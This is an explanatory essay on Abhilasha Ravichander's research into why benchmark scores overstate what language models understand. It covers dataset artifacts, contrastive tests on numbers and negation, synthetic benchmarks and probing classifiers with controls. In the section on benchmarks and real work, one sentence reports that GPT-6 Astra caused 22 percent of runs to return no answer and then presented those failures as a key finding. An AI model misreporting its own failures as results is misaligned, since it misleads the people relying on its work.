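# Abhilasha Ravichander on why benchmark success overstates what language models understand

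## The argument and where it comes from

Abhilasha Ravichander is a computer scientist who studies how language models work and how researchers test them. Since 2018, she and various co-authors have published studies in which a model does well on a test, and they then alter the test or add a control and find that the good result supports less than it seemed to. Together, these studies make a case that success on benchmarks overstates what language models understand. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. No single paper lays out the whole case, and some of the links between papers are an interpretation of the work as a whole. Ravichander was the lead author of some of the papers and one of a dozen or more authors on others.

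Ravichander received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2022. Her curriculum vitae then lists research posts at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and at the University of Washington, and a faculty position at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany from November 2025. Her web page lists "Data-Centric Interpretability", the study of how training data shapes what a model later does, first among her group's interests. This emphasis is fairly recent. Her invited talks in 2021 and 2022 were mostly about interpreting the performance of models, and by 2023 she was asking in a title how to get to transparent models.

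### Benchmarks, baselines and artifacts

Much of the earlier work uses a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if the premise is "The museum sold forty tickets before noon," the hypothesis "The museum sold more than thirty tickets before noon" follows from it, and "Nobody bought a ticket before noon" contradicts it. "Most of the visitors were students" does neither, because it could be true or false given the premise.

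A score on such a task means little without something to compare it to. The usual minimum for comparison is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports a majority baseline of 36.5 percent for MultiNLI, a widely used dataset with 392,702 training pairs. That figure is for the development set, the data researchers hold back to check a model.

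A program can beat the majority baseline without making any inferences. Suppose a dataset has 300 pairs, a hundred for each of the three answers, and the people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "nobody" and "never", so that 60 of the hundred contradictions contain such a word and no other pair does. A program that answers "contradiction" when it finds one of those words and "follows" otherwise gets 160 pairs right, or 53 percent, against a majority baseline of 33 percent. It ignores the premises, so it cannot have inferred anything from them. The writers' habit is a dataset artifact, an accidental pattern that lets a program find answers without the intended skill.

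The figures here are invented, but the problem is real. Ravichander and colleagues cite five papers from 2018 alone on artifacts, including one Ravichander wrote with Aakanksha Naik and others.

### Datasets as proxies

*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, presented at a conference in 2021, also states the worry most generally. It describes datasets as proxies for tasks and says that "proxies are imperfect reflections". People value a good MultiNLI score only as a sign that a model can tell what follows from what, and they use the dataset because it is available and can be scored.

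Ravichander and colleagues describe two ways the proxy can fail. A dataset can contain artifacts, which are features that correlate with the correct label in that dataset but are irrelevant to the task. They call these alternate "explanations" of the right answers. A dataset can also leave skills out. If no pair in an NLI dataset depends on a number, a model that cannot tell forty from thirty loses no points for it. The two faults need separate fixes, because removing every artifact from such a dataset would still leave numerical skills untested.

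There is a further difficulty, which seems to me the deeper one for anybody who wants to read a skill off a score.

For most real datasets, nobody can say exactly which skills the questions require, or how much of each. Without that information, the only support for the claim that a score demonstrates a given skill is the name of the test. The remark about proxies, though, follows the words "we speculate" in the paper's closing discussion, and the experiments before it concern something narrower.

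During her doctorate, Ravichander also worked on the gap between benchmark questions and the questions that systems receive in use. In a workshop profile, UT Austin's *Abhilasha Ravichander*, she criticizes the usual evaluations of question-answering systems for missing the needs of many users. Some people speak to a device that mishears them, some mistype their questions, and others use a translation program. A benchmark of clean written English doesn't measure how a system handles the resulting errors.

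### Three inferences and their remedies

People get from a good result to a claim of understanding by way of three inferences, and the papers question all of them.

One mistake is to infer from a high score that a model has the skill the test is named after. The program that looks for "nobody" scores 53 percent on a test of inference without making any inferences. The remedy is to use contrastive examples, which are near-identical inputs edited so that the right answer changes or stays the same in a known way. For example, a tester could keep the hypothesis "Nobody bought a ticket before noon" and change the premise to "The museum sold no tickets before noon." The hypothesis now follows from the premise, but it still contains "nobody," so the program gets the pair wrong. Ravichander's main studies of this sort are EQUATE (2019), on numbers, and CondaQA (2022), on negation.

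Someone who distrusts scores may look inside the model instead, but this can involve a second inference, that the model uses a property because the property can be read from it. The standard tool is a probing classifier, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the tense of a verb, from the numbers by which the model represents a sentence. The classifier's success does not show that the model relies on tense. As a control, Ravichander and colleagues trained the model on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. The classifier could still read tense about as well as without this control.

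Their paper describes how distrust of benchmark scores led to looking inside models. It first considers two ways to repair benchmarks. Researchers can label a few test items by the linguistic skill involved and report accuracy on those, but a model may get these items right through artifacts too. They can also build special challenge tests, but these are expensive and rarely isolate one skill cleanly. Probing looked attractive because it seemed to avoid both problems.

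The last inference is that a model that succeeds on a test will also succeed on new cases. This holds only if the test items were themselves new to the model. When benchmark items are in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a correct answer may be memorized. Outsiders can check for this directly only if they have access to the training data. In a 2025 study of memorization, Ravichander and eight co-authors looked for traces of training text in models whose makers don't release the data.

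None of these papers connects the point about training data to the point about probing, so that link is an interpretation. It is a natural one, because in both cases information can be present without affecting what the model does. A benchmark question that appears in the training data may have played no part in the model's answer, just as a tense that a classifier can detect may play no part in the model's decision. Researchers with access to the training data can check whether it contains the question, but they need a further experiment to find out whether that affected the answer.

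"Probe" has three technical senses in this work. It can mean the classifier just described. It can also mean a cloze question, in which the model fills in a missing word ("A robin is a ___") and researchers infer what it knows from the answer. In the memorization study, it means a test in which researchers remove a hard-to-guess word from a passage and see whether the model can restore it. A good result with the classifier means that the information is readable, while a good result on a cloze question means that the model appears to know something, and one on the memorization test suggests that the model was trained on the passage.

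### In her own words

Ravichander's public remarks support parts of this reconstruction. The abstract of her talk *Illuminating Generative AI*, in the event calendar of MPI-INF, a sister institute, names the opacity of language models as "a primary obstacle to having reliable systems". On training data she has been more specific. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's models memorized copyrighted content, new study suggests*, a digest of press coverage of the 2025 study, she stressed the importance of being able to probe and audit models scientifically. ("Probe" there has its ordinary meaning.)

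She has also appeared on two podcasts, Minds Matter in 2024 and Women in AI Research in August 2025. According to the episode description in Women in AI Research's *All Episodes*, the 2025 episode covered hallucinations (false statements that models produce), the development of factuality benchmarks, data transparency, and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model).

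Ravichander builds benchmarks herself, including EQUATE, CondaQA and HALoGEN, a 2025 test for hallucinations that won an award at a leading conference in the field. She seems to object to careless conclusions from scores rather than to benchmarks themselves, and to favor tests that make such conclusions harder to draw.

### What "understanding" means

By the papers' working definition, a model understands something if it gives right answers for reasons that hold up when the input changes in ways that matter. This definition concerns behaviour and its causes, so passing every test in these papers would not show whether a model is conscious or has inner experience.

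The paper that does most to separate understanding from the mere production of good answers is one on which Ravichander was the ninth of fourteen authors. West, Lu, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, start from a line of the physicist Richard Feynman's, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and ask whether a model might create what it does not understand. In people, they argue, basic understanding nearly always comes before the ability to produce expert work. Their hypothesis is that in generative models it need not. Write g for performance at generating answers to a task t, and u for performance on tests of understanding. The hypothesis is then:

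g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model are equally good at producing answers, the person will be better at understanding them, by more than some reasonably large margin ε.

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model that could write an answer to a question had to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about text it had just written. For instance, the model wrote a news article to fit a given summary, then had to choose the best summary of its own article.

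The selective test covered 13 datasets, from dialogue to natural language inference, and the language models in both tests were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model was better than humans at writing answers but worse than humans at choosing the correct one. On 7, this was true of both models. In the interrogative test, the models often made errors when answering questions about their own text, and humans who read the same text consistently did better. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house. The story mentions years of "sketching designs", but when asked, GPT-4 answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

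These results are about the models of 2023, and the scores are no guide to what current models can do. The design also has some weaknesses. In the selective test, the human "generation" score came from reference answers already in the datasets, which paid workers judged for correctness, so the people who wrote the answers were not the people who chose among them. In the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly. That is sensible for a short story and perhaps less so for a long technical article. They also acknowledge earlier studies in which models did find mistakes in their own output, which does not fit easily with a simple picture of models that write fluently but cannot understand what they read.

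Contamination is another possibility, but the authors expect it to affect writing and choosing alike, and they point out that the interrogative test uses newly written text that could not have been in any model's training data. This reply is convincing for the interrogative test but weaker for the selective test, because seeing a dataset in training might well help more with one format than with the other. One explanation they suggest for the gap is that models train on so much text that they can reuse existing solutions where a person would have to reason.

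Multiple choice also has problems. In 2024 Ravichander wrote a paper with Nishant Balepur and Rachel Rudinger on how language models answer multiple-choice questions "without the question", in the words of its title. The paper is listed in Ravichander's earlier curriculum vitae.

The most telling result in *The Generative AI Paradox* came from changing the wrong answers. On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic. When West and colleagues substituted subtly wrong alternatives, designed so that artifacts would not help, its accuracy fell to 19 percent, while human accuracy stayed high. The drop was much smaller on FaithDial, a dialogue dataset, and they noticed that the model made most of its mistakes where the candidate answers were long. Still, testing only the easy version of XSUM would have produced a perfect score.

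## Tests that change the numbers, the negation or the wording

West and colleagues made a test harder by changing the wrong answers. Ravichander's studies with contrastive examples instead change the text the model reads, often by only a number or a phrase.

### Numbers

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tests natural language inference about quantities, using five sets of sentence pairs. Three use real text: 968 pairs from CNN articles and their summaries, 250 from economics headlines on Reddit, and 166 from older inference datasets. The other two are synthetic, with 7,500 pairs on expressions like "less than 700" and 722 made from arithmetic word problems. Some pairs need only a subtraction, while others combine numbers with general knowledge, as when the premise gives two suspects' ages as 16 and 17 and the hypothesis mentions two teen suspects.

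The team ran nine published models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, on all five sets. On average the models scored 0.7 points below the majority baseline, and five of them fell below it. GPT did best, at 5.8 points above the baseline.

The results behind that average varied widely. On the news pairs every model beat the baseline, GPT and BERT by more than 20 points. On the Reddit pairs none did, but that baseline is hard to beat because it uses the most common answer in the test set, which the models had no way to know. The arithmetic pairs are the cleanest evidence because their two answers are equally common. No model beat the baseline on them by even one point.

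Ravichander, Naik and colleagues tested whether the good scores on news came from numerical reasoning. They took news pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise and both contained a number, then changed the number in the hypothesis. For example, one premise reports 79 deaths in a crash. Changing the hypothesis from 79 deaths to 80 changes the right answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

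On the resulting 218 pairs, GPT's accuracy fell from 72.04 to 51.18 percent, which the team took as a sign that GPT relied on verbal cues. They also tested their own symbolic program, which extracts each number with its unit and looks for an equation that gets the hypothesis's number from the numbers in the premise. Its accuracy rose from 75.36 to 98.1 percent, but on the three sets of real text it averaged only half a point above the majority baseline.

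The label "contradicts" assumes that both sentences describe the same event. If they describe two different crashes, 79 deaths in one is compatible with 80 in the other, and the right answer is "neither". Answers of "neither" made up 42.7 percent of GPT's errors on the altered pairs, or about 21 percentage points of accuracy. If those answers count as correct, GPT scores about 72 percent, the same as before the change.

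So GPT may usually have detected that the hypothesis no longer followed, and failed only to label the pair a contradiction. Ravichander and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model had learned to associate certain words with certain labels. The published figures don't show which is right, and the arithmetic pairs are stronger evidence against these models.

### Negation

A negation can also reverse what follows from a passage, but early language models often answered as if it weren't there. Rezaei and Blanco's *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) repeats an example from an earlier study, in which BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of ___" and "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog".

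Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, built a much larger test, with 14,182 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The passages contain over 200 different negation cues, from "not" and "in the absence of" to the "il-" in "illegal". Paid workers edited each passage in three ways:

- A paraphrase edit expresses the same negation in other words.
- A scope edit keeps the cue but changes what it applies to.
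- An affirmative edit removes the negation.

The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four versions. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a musician owns except a guitar and a car. In the scope edit, only the car survives, so the answer to whether the musician could play the guitar after the fire changes from yes to no, although most of the words stay the same.

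Accuracy counts each of these answers separately. Group consistency is the share of groups of related inputs for which a model answers every member correctly. Here, each group is one question asked about all four versions. The best model, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, had been trained on 20 question-answering datasets before Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović trained it further on CondaQA's training questions. It reached 73.26 percent accuracy and 42.18 percent consistency, while people reached 91.94 and 81.58 percent.

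A gap of about 39 points in consistency looks much worse than one of about 19 points in accuracy. But some drop is automatic when a score requires four right answers in a row. If the four answers were independent of one another, the expected consistency would be:

model: 0.7326⁴ ≈ 0.29  people: 0.9194⁴ ≈ 0.71

That alone would produce a gap of about 43 points. Real answers within a group are not independent, and both the model and the people did better than this calculation predicts. Still, the gap in consistency is no larger than expected from the gap in accuracy, so it adds little evidence that the model is unusually erratic. Consistency is more useful for detecting guesswork, because always giving the most common answer earns 47.75 percent accuracy on CondaQA but only 1.35 percent consistency.

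Ravichander and colleagues compared two kinds of scope edit, using questions that the best model had answered correctly for the original passage. When the edit left the right answer unchanged, the model was still right 91.03 percent of the time. When the edit changed the right answer, it was right 63.23 percent of the time. A model that always repeated its first answer would score 100 percent on the first kind of edit and 0 on the second, while a perfect model would score 100 percent on both. The best model correctly changed its answer for many of the edits that required it, but failed on more than a third.

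The model did less well on 1,080 pairs where removing the negation changes the answer, changing its prediction 43.52 percent of the time. Ravichander and colleagues still concluded, contrary to some earlier work, that models are sensitive to negation "to some extent".

### Wording

Paraphrasing should not change a model's answers. The best model on CondaQA handled paraphrased negations well, answering 72.80 percent of questions correctly for both the original and the paraphrase, almost the same as its overall accuracy. Models did worse when researchers reworded questions about facts the models had learned in training.

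Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, including Ravichander, asked in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) whether models complete the same fact in the same way when the wording changes. They wrote 328 paraphrases of cloze questions, covering 38 relations. For the relation between a country and its capital, for example, a tester might compare "The capital of Kenya is ___" with "Kenya's capital city is ___".

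"Consistency" here means giving the same answer both times, even if it is wrong. A model that fills both blanks with "Mombasa" is consistent, although the answer is wrong and would get no credit on CondaQA. The test also has to avoid penalizing a model for choosing between two right answers. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), a follow-up study, explains that the test therefore covers only relations with a single correct answer and makes the model choose from a fixed list of candidates.

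All the models Elazar and colleagues tested had poor consistency, though it varied widely from one relation to another. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that two multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in other languages.

In 2020, Ravichander had already studied an even smaller change, from singular to plural. BERT could often name the category a thing belongs to, and the study tested whether it still could when, for example, "A robin is a ___" became "Robins are ___". *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* cites this work among studies that found models brittle under irrelevant changes to the input. Because a single cloze question also tests how a model responds to that particular phrasing, a test of whether the model has learned a fact should use several phrasings.

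### Newer models and tests written by models

The models described so far are long out of date. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, report CondaQA scores for two later models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3. The table compares these scores with the 2022 results and includes the consistency expected if the four answers were independent.

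| | Accuracy (%) | Four independent answers (%) | Group consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9 | 71 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B (2022) | 73.3 | 29 | 42.2 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 72.4 | 27 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2025) | 78.8 | 39 | 48.5 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the newer models answered a smaller set of questions, their accuracy figures cover only the original passages, and they had no training on CondaQA. The fairer comparison is with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that also had no such training and reached 54.00 percent accuracy and 16.32 percent consistency in 2022. Models had improved a great deal by early 2025 but were still well behind people. Both newer models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

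Gill, Ravichander and Marasović mainly study whether a language model could write such benchmarks itself. Paying people to write them is slow and expensive. The original CondaQA took 36 workers about seven months. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and of DROP, a benchmark on reasoning with quantities.

They broke the task into steps, generated eight questions for each passage and filtered out the bad ones, because the instructions written for human workers gave poor results. Of the resulting questions, 72.8 percent for CondaQA and 88.7 percent for DROP followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and generated items, and they preferred the generated ones more often for most types of item.

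The model did well by that standard, but the generated tests were mostly easier. GPT-4o scored 69.8 percent accuracy on the human-written CondaQA items and 84.1 percent on the generated ones. On DROP, o3-mini's score rose from 74.3 to 90.9. Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated items, which followed the guidelines closely, contain regular patterns or lack the inventiveness of human writing.

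The order of the models changed too. Of the five models tested on both versions of CondaQA, Llama 3.3 had the highest group consistency on the human version, at 51.2 percent, and the lowest on the generated one, at 36.4 percent. This reordering could partly be chance, because the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 43 groups in one version and 44 in the other, so one group changes a score by more than two percentage points. The rise in accuracy is better supported because it appears for all five models on both benchmarks, though it is tiny for Llama on CondaQA.

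### Benchmark scores and real work

If two tests have the same name and the same guidelines but rank models differently, at least one of them is partly measuring something else. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Ravichander raises a version of this concern in describing datasets as imperfect proxies for tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews how the makers of language-model benchmarks address construct validity in 445 articles from leading conferences. It warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading", and it offers a checklist for building new benchmarks.

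Researchers in other fields have long had ways to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Two tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different results (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The two versions of CondaQA did poorly on an informal check of convergent validity.

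Another approach is to compare benchmark scores with performance at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe how staff graded the output against the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, though Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The two models were also about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, where Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 and Fable 164.

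In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model's benchmark scores may not match its performance on real work. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Models also make mistakes in real work that a test with fixed answers would never reveal. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

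Epoch used few tasks, though, and all came from one employer, so tasks from a different office might have produced different scores. An index can also hide differences that the benchmarks record. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall but three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Similar scores on the index therefore don't mean two models are equally good at any particular job. A mismatch between the index and real work can come from averaging rather than from faults in the benchmarks.

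Such faults are fairly common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch graded four benchmarks in its latest reviews and marked three as flawed. Four others provided too little information for a verdict.

All-or-nothing scoring, the idea behind group consistency, is also used in tests of office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a benchmark of 91 tasks built from emails, meeting transcripts and other files. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, met the largest share of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. By the same arithmetic as in CondaQA, a worker who met each of 20 independent criteria 90 percent of the time would complete only about 12 percent of tasks perfectly.

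### Passing weakness or missing ability

Defenders of a model can argue that a failed contrastive test shows a weakness that a better prompt, more training or the next model would remove. CondaQA offers some support for this, because plain questions did not bring out everything InstructGPT could do. When Ravichander and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering, its group consistency rose from 20.30 to 27.28 percent, and its consistency on scope edits alone rose from 36.40 to 45.08 percent.

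Extra training has had mixed results. Ravichander and colleagues cite a 2020 study of negation by Geiger and others in which training on examples from the new test fixed the failure. But on CondaQA, the best model still fell far short of people after training on all 5,832 training questions.

Rezaei and Blanco tried a more general remedy, further training BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on ordinary Wikipedia text. In one task, the model predicted whether the next sentence would contain a negation. In another, it had to tell the real next sentence from a copy with a negation added or removed. The gains on CondaQA ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 percent. The second task raised the group consistency of the larger version of BERT from 3.6 to 11.1 percent, but the model still made at least one error in nearly nine out of ten groups.

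Later models support the defenders' argument. In 2019 the first GPT scored 50 percent on EQUATE's arithmetic pairs, no better than the majority baseline, and language models have since proved open problems in mathematics. It would have been a mistake to conclude from EQUATE that such systems could never learn to handle numbers. But the defenders' reply does not justify the original scores. Even if more training would have taught a model to handle the negation correctly, the model still got it wrong when tested, and people who relied on it at the time got wrong answers.

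Test designers can help separate the two possibilities by providing training questions. CondaQA includes them, so researchers can check whether a failure persists after training, but EQUATE has only test sets. If a little training removes the failure, the first score probably reflected an unfamiliar format. However, training can also teach a model the test's artifacts, so researchers should check that group consistency has risen along with accuracy.

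## Reading a model's internal states, with controls

Passing a contrastive test does not necessarily show what information a model relied on. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal states, often with a probing classifier.

### How a probing classifier works

A model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. To find out whether this representation contains information about tense, researchers first train the model on a task such as NLI and then freeze it so that it can't change. They run new sentences through the model and save the representations. Then they train a small classifier to tell from a representation alone whether the main verb is in the past or present tense, and score it on sentences it has not seen.

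A classifier that scores 80 percent against a majority baseline of 50 percent has found something in the model's internal states that correlates with tense. This does not show that the model uses tense to do its task. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov observes that early work largely took such use for granted. The procedure does not test it, because the classifier's score is calculated without the model's answers to the original task.

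### A model with no use for tense

Ravichander and colleagues built the past-tense training data described earlier as a control. Tense is no help in it, so the inference should fail. They kept only the MultiNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs, under a fifth of the total. Because a smaller training set could itself change the result, they also trained a comparison model on the same number of ordinary pairs.

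One of their models was a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. This version averages the results into one representation. The classifier predicted tense with 82.79 percent accuracy from the representations of the model trained on the control dataset, and with 82.93 percent accuracy from those of its comparison model. The control model was slightly more accurate on past-tense NLI pairs, at 65.08 percent against 63.53 percent.

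The team repeated this with four kinds of model and three properties (tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was). The largest gap in the twelve comparisons was 2.62 points. The properties were easier to read from the comparison model's representations in ten of the twelve, and its average advantage across all twelve was 0.8 points. Training on varied data may therefore add a little information, but most of it was there without that training.

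The control is imperfect. The automatic rules that sorted the pairs matched the standard tense labels only 89.37 percent of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably got through. The rules also controlled the tense of only the main verb, and a sentence can contain other verbs. Tense might therefore have been slightly useful to the control model.

### Where the information comes from

Much of the information about tense was there before the NLI training began. The models started from pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing individual words, learned earlier from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging BiLSTM from random vectors instead and trained it on all of MultiNLI, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.4 percent. About two thirds of the margin over chance had therefore depended on the pretrained vectors and can't be credited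 to the NLI training.

With random starting vectors, the classifier identified tense with 63.07 percent accuracy from the control model and 63.75 percent from the comparison model, so its accuracy still did not depend on whether tense was useful.

An artificial task removes the doubts about sorting real sentences. The premise and hypothesis are strings of letters, and the hypothesis "follows" if it begins with the same letter as the premise, a or b, so "ab" follows from "a" but "ba" does not. The researchers then inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. The model solved the task perfectly, yet a classifier reading its internal states could still tell with 90.3 percent accuracy whether a string contained a c, against a majority baseline of 50.2 percent.

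A model may keep a useless letter because it has room to store it and no pressure to discard it. Ravichander and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 units. Smaller models did the task equally well but kept less information about the c.

### What follows about ordinary models

These results show that information can be readable from a model's internal states without being useful to the task, but they don't show that ordinary NLI models ignore tense. The comparison model was trained on pairs in which tense varied, and it may well have relied on tense. Its probing score would be much the same whether or not it did.

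Ravichander and colleagues left transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and today's large language models, to future work. This does little to weaken their main point, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, but it leaves open how often the rule fails in current models.

They also argue that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a model does its task equally well after researchers suppress a property, it doesn't need that property. If it does worse, the suppression may have also destroyed something else. But suppression is hard. When they trained the letter-string model to hide the random c, a fresh classifier could still read it with at least 94.5 percent accuracy at every setting, better than before.

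They still think probes are useful for finding out what a representation contains, regardless of how it got there. This matters to anyone who plans to reuse the representation for another task.

### Did the classifier learn the answer itself?

The classifier may also learn the property on its own, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "museum" might always count as a preposition. No language model can have learned these labels in advance, so a classifier that gets them right must have memorized them, and it might have memorized the real parts of speech too. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

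*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, gives an example from ELMo, an early language model. A classifier read parts of speech from ELMo's second layer with 97.0 percent accuracy, but it reached 97.1 percent on a random representation that had learned nothing. ELMo seemed to contribute nothing by accuracy alone, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher, which suggests that the classifier on the random representation was largely recognizing individual words.

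Despite the similar names, a control task tests the classifier without changing the model, while a control dataset changes the model's training data. A classifier can pass Hewitt and Liang's control task and still detect a property that the model never uses.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two openly available language models. A classifier could have detected only how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

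Flawed test data can distort probing results. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. On one part-of-speech test, memorizing those items was enough to reach 97 percent accuracy. When they removed such items, classifiers on randomly initialized models lost more accuracy than those on pretrained models in 11 of the 17 datasets. Probing is meant to look past benchmark artifacts, but artifacts in these datasets had hidden a real difference between trained and untrained models.

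### Removing the property

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see how the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's representation, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier could beat the majority baseline by more than one point. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random.

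Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was about 94 percent. It was so high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.

| Property removed | Majority baseline (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
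| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A classifier identified where phrases start with accuracy 26 points above the baseline, yet removing that information from BERT did not lower the model's accuracy. For types of name, the classifier beat the baseline by only 7 points, but removing the information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a classifier could identify a property and how much BERT relied on it, though they could have detected only a very strong correlation with six properties.

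The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing grammatical relations took 738 directions, and deleting that many at random damaged word prediction almost as badly. Information about where a phrase starts is also useful to BERT in some cases. When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, removing this information lowered the word-prediction score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for random deletion. Removing it from some middle layers also had an effect.

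Elazar and colleagues note that their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and may also remove correlated information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns these two problems into criteria for judging such methods. An intervention should be complete, changing all of the property, and selective, changing nothing else.

Other experiments found that models do use information that classifiers can extract. Lasri and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, erased information about number (singular or plural) from BERT, which made it worse at matching verbs to subjects. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports similar evidence from making BERT's representation encode the opposite number. In a 2023 case study, Michael Hanna and others found that number could be extracted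 from the representations of many words in a sentence but that BERT used it in only a few of them, which helps to reconcile these results with the sceptical ones.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers* also warns that its method can never prove that a model does *not* use a property, because the model might store it in a form the method misses. This seems to contradict Ravichander and colleagues, who give more weight to negative results. They mostly agree when the removal is complete, because a model that still performs well without the property doesn't need it. The model might still normally use the property, though, and rely on something else only when the property is removed.

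### Large language models

Recent experiments on larger models show the same gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studied how Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, represents people's birth years. It compared an ordinary linear probe with a regularized one, whose training penalizes large weights. The ordinary probe was much more accurate, with a squared error of 0.07 against the regularized probe's 0.25, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

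They then took the model's internal state for one person, replaced the part along the probe's direction with the same part of the state for someone born in another decade, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the ordinary probe, the error was 13.7, the same as if they had changed nothing. The regularized probe reduced it to 7.1. A direction found by searching directly for causal effect did only slightly better, at 6.4.

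The explanation lies in how a linear probe sets its weights. Once the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each is:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year, σ² is the activations' variance along the direction, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose a direction that the model uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, while an unused direction has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With λ/n at 1.25, the value that worked best for Llama, the weights fall to 0.19 and 0.0008.

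Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored each probe on the same 8,000 prompts, so overfitting could account for some of the ordinary probe's accuracy. They also chose the regularization penalty based on its effect on the model, so regularization alone does not guarantee that a probe has found what the model uses.

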